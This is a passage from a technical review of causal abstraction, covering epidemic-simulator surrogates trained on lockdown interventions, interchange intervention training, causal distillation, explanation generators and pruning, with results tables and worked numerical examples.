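Such gains can come from the causal structure or from the data and training used with it. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) separates the two by comparing models with and without a causal graph on matched data. When the models could observe everything, the graph had no direct effect, and both had the same out-of-distribution error. The graph helped when the layout changed and when the models saw only part of the environment, where it stopped errors from spreading. In a test of changed conditions, it made no difference when only the agents' behaviour shifted and helped most when the joint state of the environment shifted.

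The null result is compatible with Richens and Everitt's theorem. If two systems are equally robust to every shift, the theorem implies that both have learned the causal structure, including the one built without a causal graph. Richens and Everitt regard their result as a theoretical justification for causal representation learning. It supports the goal of learning causal structure, but gives no reason to expect an explicit causal module to do so sooner than ordinary training on varied data.

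The same study describes learning robust causal representations from correlated, low-level sensor data and few interventions as "practically intractable". The benefits of a causal graph are therefore clearest when somebody already knows the right variables and the model can't observe everything it needs.

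## Epidemic simulators and compressed networks: cheaper models that keep the causal structure

A high-level causal model could take less computing to run than the system it describes, reduce the data or computing needed to train a system, or make a system easier to understand. One of these benefits does not guarantee the others. For example, finding a perfect four-variable explanation of a network does not reduce the computing needed to run the network.

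The best evidence that high-level causal models need less computation comes from simulated epidemics. An agent-based simulator tracks every person in a population separately, which makes it detailed but slow. Modellers therefore build surrogates, faster models that imitate the simulator.

### How a surrogate can get a lockdown wrong

In *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Complex Simulation Models* (2024), Dyer, Bishop and colleagues used a simulator in which each cell of a grid is one person, who is susceptible, infected or recovered. At each step:

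- A susceptible person with k infected neighbours catches the disease with probability 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ. Only the four adjacent cells count as neighbours.
- An infected person recovers with probability β.
- A recovered person becomes susceptible again with probability γ.

A lockdown sets α to 0 for five steps. The surrogates track only how many people are in each state, so the abstraction map counts the people in each one.

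A surrogate can fit ordinary runs well and still mispredict the effects of lockdowns. We can illustrate this with two invented sets of rates for the classical epidemic equations, which assume that everyone mixes with everyone.

| | Slow rates | Fast rates |
|---|---|---|
| α, β, γ | 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Share infected once the epidemic settles | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Share infected after five steps of lockdown | 22% | 12% |

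Doubling all three rates doesn't change the level at which the epidemic settles. But during a lockdown there are no new infections, so the number of infected people drops by a tenth at each step with the slow rates and by a fifth with the fast ones. Data from the early phase of the epidemic would help to distinguish the slow rates from the fast ones. A more flexible surrogate, such as a neural network, can fit the same runs in many more ways.

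### Training on lockdowns

Dyer and colleagues train their surrogates as follows:

1. Draw a random intervention from a list that matters to policymakers. Here it fixes the three rates and the share of people infected at the start, and it may add a lockdown that begins between steps 5 and 10.
2. Run the simulator under that intervention and count the people in each state at every step.
3. Repeat this until there are 1,000 runs.
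4. Adjust the surrogate to make the simulator's counts as probable as possible. At the same time, adjust the intervention map, a small neural network that translates the simulator's rates into rates for the surrogate.

The map has to convert infection rates between the two models because a rate between neighbours on a grid means something different from a rate in a fully mixed population.

For comparison, they trained the same surrogates on 1,000 runs with varied rates but no lockdowns. They call these surrogates "observationally" trained, but they said in a footnote to an earlier version of the paper, *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators* (2023), that the label is a misnomer because setting the rates is also an intervention. The experiment therefore compares surrogates trained on two different sets of interventions.

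One surrogate used the classical equations, another used a recurrent neural network, and a hybrid passed the equations' output through a recurrent network. The table gives their average squared error on new runs, in the paper's units.

| Surrogate | Lockdowns in the test, none in training | Lockdowns in both | Lockdowns in neither | Lockdowns in training, none in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 49.4 | 3.48 | 2.95 | 4.13 |
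| Hybrid | 18.5 | 3.35 | 2.52 | 3.59 |
| Equations | 22.4 | 8.15 | 4.36 | 18.4 |

Training on runs with lockdowns cut the recurrent network's error on the first test about 14-fold, but it made every surrogate less accurate on runs without lockdowns. Dyer and colleagues call this loss of accuracy minor. That is fair for the two surrogates with a recurrent network, but the error of the plain equations more than quadrupled, apparently because three rates are too few to fit both kinds of run.

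The errors are large enough to change a decision. In the simulator, any lockdown leads to fewer infections than no lockdown. The recurrent network trained without lockdowns never ranked "no lockdown" worst in five repeats, and once ranked it best. In one example, the hybrid trained without lockdowns predicted that a lockdown would temporarily increase infections. None of the surrogates trained with lockdowns ranked "no lockdown" best, although the equations failed to rank it worst in two of five repeats.

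A second case study simulated grass, sheep and wolves, with bears reintroduced at a chosen time. Training on reintroductions halved the recurrent network's squared error in predicting the populations but lowered the hybrid model's error by only a fifth.

### What the surrogates save

The surrogates ran about three times faster than the simulators. Each one took about 20 minutes to train on a laptop, using data from 1,000 simulator runs. Each surrogate run saves two-thirds of the time of a simulator run, so it takes 1,500 surrogate runs to recover the time spent generating the data alone. That is reasonable for someone comparing thousands of policies, but wasteful for someone comparing ten. The saving would probably be larger for a national simulator, because a surrogate that tracks three totals takes about the same time to run however many people those totals cover.

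It is less clear that the surrogates are easier to understand. The hybrid was the most accurate surrogate under lockdowns, but it has 13,798 trained parameters. The equations are easy to read, but they had more than twice the hybrid's error. They also depend on an intervention map with 12,739 parameters, so a reader can't easily tell which simulator rates correspond to a given set of equations.

A surrogate is also reliable only for the interventions on its list. Suppose four people are infected and everyone else is susceptible. If the four stand in a square block, they have eight susceptible neighbours, so the expected number of new infections at the next step is 8α. If they are far apart, they have 16, so the expected number is 16α. "Set the number of infected people to four" is therefore ambiguous, like raising total cholesterol. The study avoids this problem because its interventions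 set the number of infected people only at the start, when the simulator places them at random. A lockdown of half the grid would need a different surrogate.

Even for the listed interventions, training minimises only the average error. If that average is 1, up to one in ten interventions could have an error of 10 or more, and a government might choose one of them. Dyer and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The bound they can calculate in practice is even looser because it also includes the simulator's randomness.

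### Later work on simulators and groups of agents

Two members of the same team have since addressed changes in background conditions. Most methods learn an abstraction under one distribution of the outside influences on a system. In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2025) consider every distribution within a chosen distance of the observed one and look for the abstraction map whose worst-case error across them is smallest. They report that their method outperformed existing ones when conditions shifted and when part of the causal model or the intervention map was wrong. The method learns only linear abstraction maps, and it still averages error over interventions, so it doesn't protect against predicting a single policy badly.

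In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) extend causal abstraction to systems whose parts pursue goals. One example is a common type of learning program made of an actor and a critic. The critic's objective is to predict rewards accurately, and the actor's is to select the action the critic rates highest. Neither has reward itself as its objective, yet a model of a single reward-maximising agent can be a valid abstraction of the pair. They also measure how closely different voting rules make a group of voters behave like one agent. They are concerned that several simple AI systems might together form an agent with goals that none of them has. A one-agent model would then make the group easier to predict, whether or not the model took less compute to run.

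*Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve, 2024) introduced Targeted Causal Reduction, a method that also aims at understanding. It uses interventions on a simulator to find a few high-level causes of one chosen outcome. Kekić and colleagues demonstrated it on toy and mechanical systems. Dyer and colleagues consider it impractical for large simulators.

### Training a network to fit a causal model

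A surrogate has to fit a system that already exists. With a neural network, researchers can also go the other way and train the system to fit a high-level model. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, call this interchange intervention training (IIT). They first posted the method in 2021, before DAS existed. DAS leaves the network's weights alone and searches for the variables, while IIT gives each variable a place in advance and changes the weights:

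1. Write a high-level model of the task.
2. Assign each of its variables to a part of the network, such as a group of neurons in one layer.
3. Pick a variable and carry out the same interchange intervention on both models. As in DAS, the loss measures how far the network's answer is from the high-level model's.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss, and repeat with other inputs. The ordinary loss for correct answers can be part of the same training.

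Their smallest example is a network that has to say whether two inputs are both 1. It has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

The network outputs "yes" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1, which is correct for all four inputs. The high-level model stores the first input in h₁ and the second in h₂.

Suppose the base input is 0, 1 and the source input is 1, 0. Copying the first variable from the source makes both stored values 1, so the high-level model outputs "yes". In the network, h₁ becomes 0.45 and h₂ stays at 0.5, which add up to 0.95, so the network outputs "no". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, giving an IIA of 81.25%.

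One update on this pair of inputs raises h₁'s weight on the first input to about 0.50 and h₂'s weight on the second to about 0.55, and slightly changes the output step. After that, all 32 swaps succeed, and the network still gives the right answer for all four inputs.

Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss reaches zero over every pair of inputs, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network. Because the researcher fixes each variable's location in the network beforehand, the match can't be a product of a flexible alignment map.

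IIT was tested on three tasks. In the first, the input was a square of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determined which of the others was the answer: the top right for 0 to 3, the bottom left for 4 to 6, and the bottom right for 7 to 9. In the second, a network turned written commands into movements on a grid. In the third, the language model BERT classified the logical relation between two sentences. The tests included inputs that differed systematically from the training examples.

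IIT gave the best results in all the experiments. The competing methods also used the high-level model, either by training the network to predict the model's variables or by using the model to generate extra examples. IIT's advantage therefore came from how it used the causal knowledge. This is more direct evidence for robustness than the prediction of errors in Llama, because here the network itself improved. But these were small tasks for which people could write down the correct algorithm.

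Interchange intervention training (IIT) doesn't reduce the computation needed to run a network, since the network stays the same size. It could reduce the training data needed if causal knowledge makes up for missing examples, as Geiger and colleagues hope. It also makes the network easier to understand, because researchers know where to look for each variable.

### Distillation and written explanations

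Distillation trains a small "student" network to imitate a large "teacher", ordinarily by matching only its outputs. Causal distillation adds the IIT loss, with the teacher replacing the handwritten high-level model. The student is trained so that the two networks should still agree after matching swaps of their internal activations. This suits language models because nobody has to write an algorithm for the task. The student runs faster than the teacher because it is smaller, but an ordinary student of the same size is just as fast. The causal loss therefore reduces the computation needed to run the student only if it lets a smaller one do the job.

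*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, December 2025) uses the same idea to explain a classifier's decisions in words. The classifier is already trained and judges images and text together, for example whether a meme is offensive. GPT-2 Small receives the classifier's internal representation of the meme and writes an explanation. During training, a copy of the classifier's final layers reads GPT-2's output and has to reproduce the original decision. The copy also has to agree with the original after a random 20% of the neurons in those layers are swapped.

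In most cases, adding the causal losses improved both the system's match with the classifier's decisions and its score on a faithfulness test, compared with imitation alone. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues also give a proof that the complete explainer is a causal abstraction of the classifier.

That proof gives only limited support to the written explanations. The copied layers take as input GPT-2's scores for every word in its vocabulary, summed over the whole text, rather than the finished sentence, and those scores can carry information that the chosen words do not. GPT-2 also learned to write explanations from examples by people, who had no access to the classifier's reasons. The explainer could therefore pass every swap test while producing sentences that sound plausible but don't reflect those reasons.

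CAuSE adds computation. Its designers call the retraining lightweight, but it involves about 450 million parameters for each combination of classifier and dataset, and each explanation then uses about 270 million. If the explanations are faithful, they reduce the time a person needs to understand a decision.

### Pruning and merging neurons

Engineers often shrink a trained network by removing neurons, or pruning. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) treats pruning as a form of causal abstraction. Suppose a neuron's value stays close to 0.5, and it feeds a later neuron with a weight of 2. Fixing the value at 0.5 makes its contribution to the later neuron exactly 1, so an engineer can delete it and add 1 to the later neuron's bias. Merging works similarly, but replaces the deleted neuron with a weighted sum of the remaining ones.

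The pruned network is then the high-level model, and its remaining neurons are the variables. The abstraction map returns the values of these neurons, so there is no alignment map to learn.

Removing the neurons whose values vary least can select different neurons in networks that compute the same thing, because variance depends on each neuron's scale. For example, multiplying a neuron's value by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 changes its variance but not the network's output. When Asiaee rescaled neurons by random factors in this way, selection by variance kept only about half of the same neurons as before, no more than chance would produce. A score that multiplies the variance by the squared size of the outgoing weights kept exactly the same neurons, because the changes in variance and weights cancel out.

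Asiaee tested the pruned networks by swapping each remaining neuron with probability one half, in both the original and the pruned network, and checking whether the two networks gave the same answer.

| Neurons kept in the pruned layer | Small image network, chosen by the score | Small image network, chosen at random | Larger image network, chosen by the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 86% | 72% | 63% |
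| 50% | 68% | 54% | 37% |
| 25% | 48% | 38% | 16% |

Selecting by the score works better than selecting at random, but agreement falls quickly as the layer shrinks. On the small network, selecting by variance was only about one to three percentage points worse than selecting by the score.

Pruned models look much better when judged by ordinary accuracy. In another image model, DeiT-Tiny, Asiaee pruned one layer and then trained the model further. Every method ended within 0.7 percentage points of the original 84.6% accuracy, and the highest accuracy, 85.3%, came from keeping a random quarter of the neurons. Further training can evidently restore accuracy after almost any choice of which neurons to keep, though it may also change what those neurons do.

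The pruning affected only one layer of DeiT-Tiny, so it removed few parameters. The pruned versions had 5.32 to 5.47 million, which implies a reduction of about 4% at most. The swap tests used other networks, which had no further training. The study therefore doesn't show that a network can become much smaller and still match the original under intervention. Pruning also doesn't necessarily make a network easier to understand, since the remaining neurons mean no more to a reader than before.

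### What the savings cost

Pruning and distillation take their target from an existing network, but IIT requires someone to write the high-level model, and nobody knows how to write one for most of what a language model does. The four-digit task also required a label for every digit in the square, even though only one of them is the answer.

A wrong high-level model does more harm in training than in analysis. If a researcher tests a trained network for a variable that it doesn't use, a low IIA may reveal the mistake, whereas IIT would push the network to use that variable. Suppose the network predicts heart disease, and the high-level model contains only total cholesterol. To minimize the loss, the network would have to ignore the difference between LDL and HDL. The explanation would then be faithful, and IIA could be perfect, but the network would be worse at predicting heart disease.

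The extra interventions also take computing time. Each IIT update needs a run on the source input as well as the base input, so it can take up to about twice the computing of an ordinary update. Checking a reduced model afterwards takes more runs, although the betting method for certifying fidelity reduced the number of runs 10- to 30-fold in Asiaee's experiments. A certificate for gentle swaps doesn't cover severe ones, so a new use may need new tests.

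A surrogate can also match its simulator when the simulator is wrong. The epidemic simulator's lockdown stops every infection at once, which no real lockdown does, and a perfect surrogate would copy that error. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* gives an example of the opposite problem, in which a model that correctly predicts the effects of real actions becomes incorrect after an abstraction that meets a standard definition. A policymaker who relies on a surrogate therefore has to check the simulator against real epidemics and check that each intervention in the surrogate still corresponds to something a government can do.
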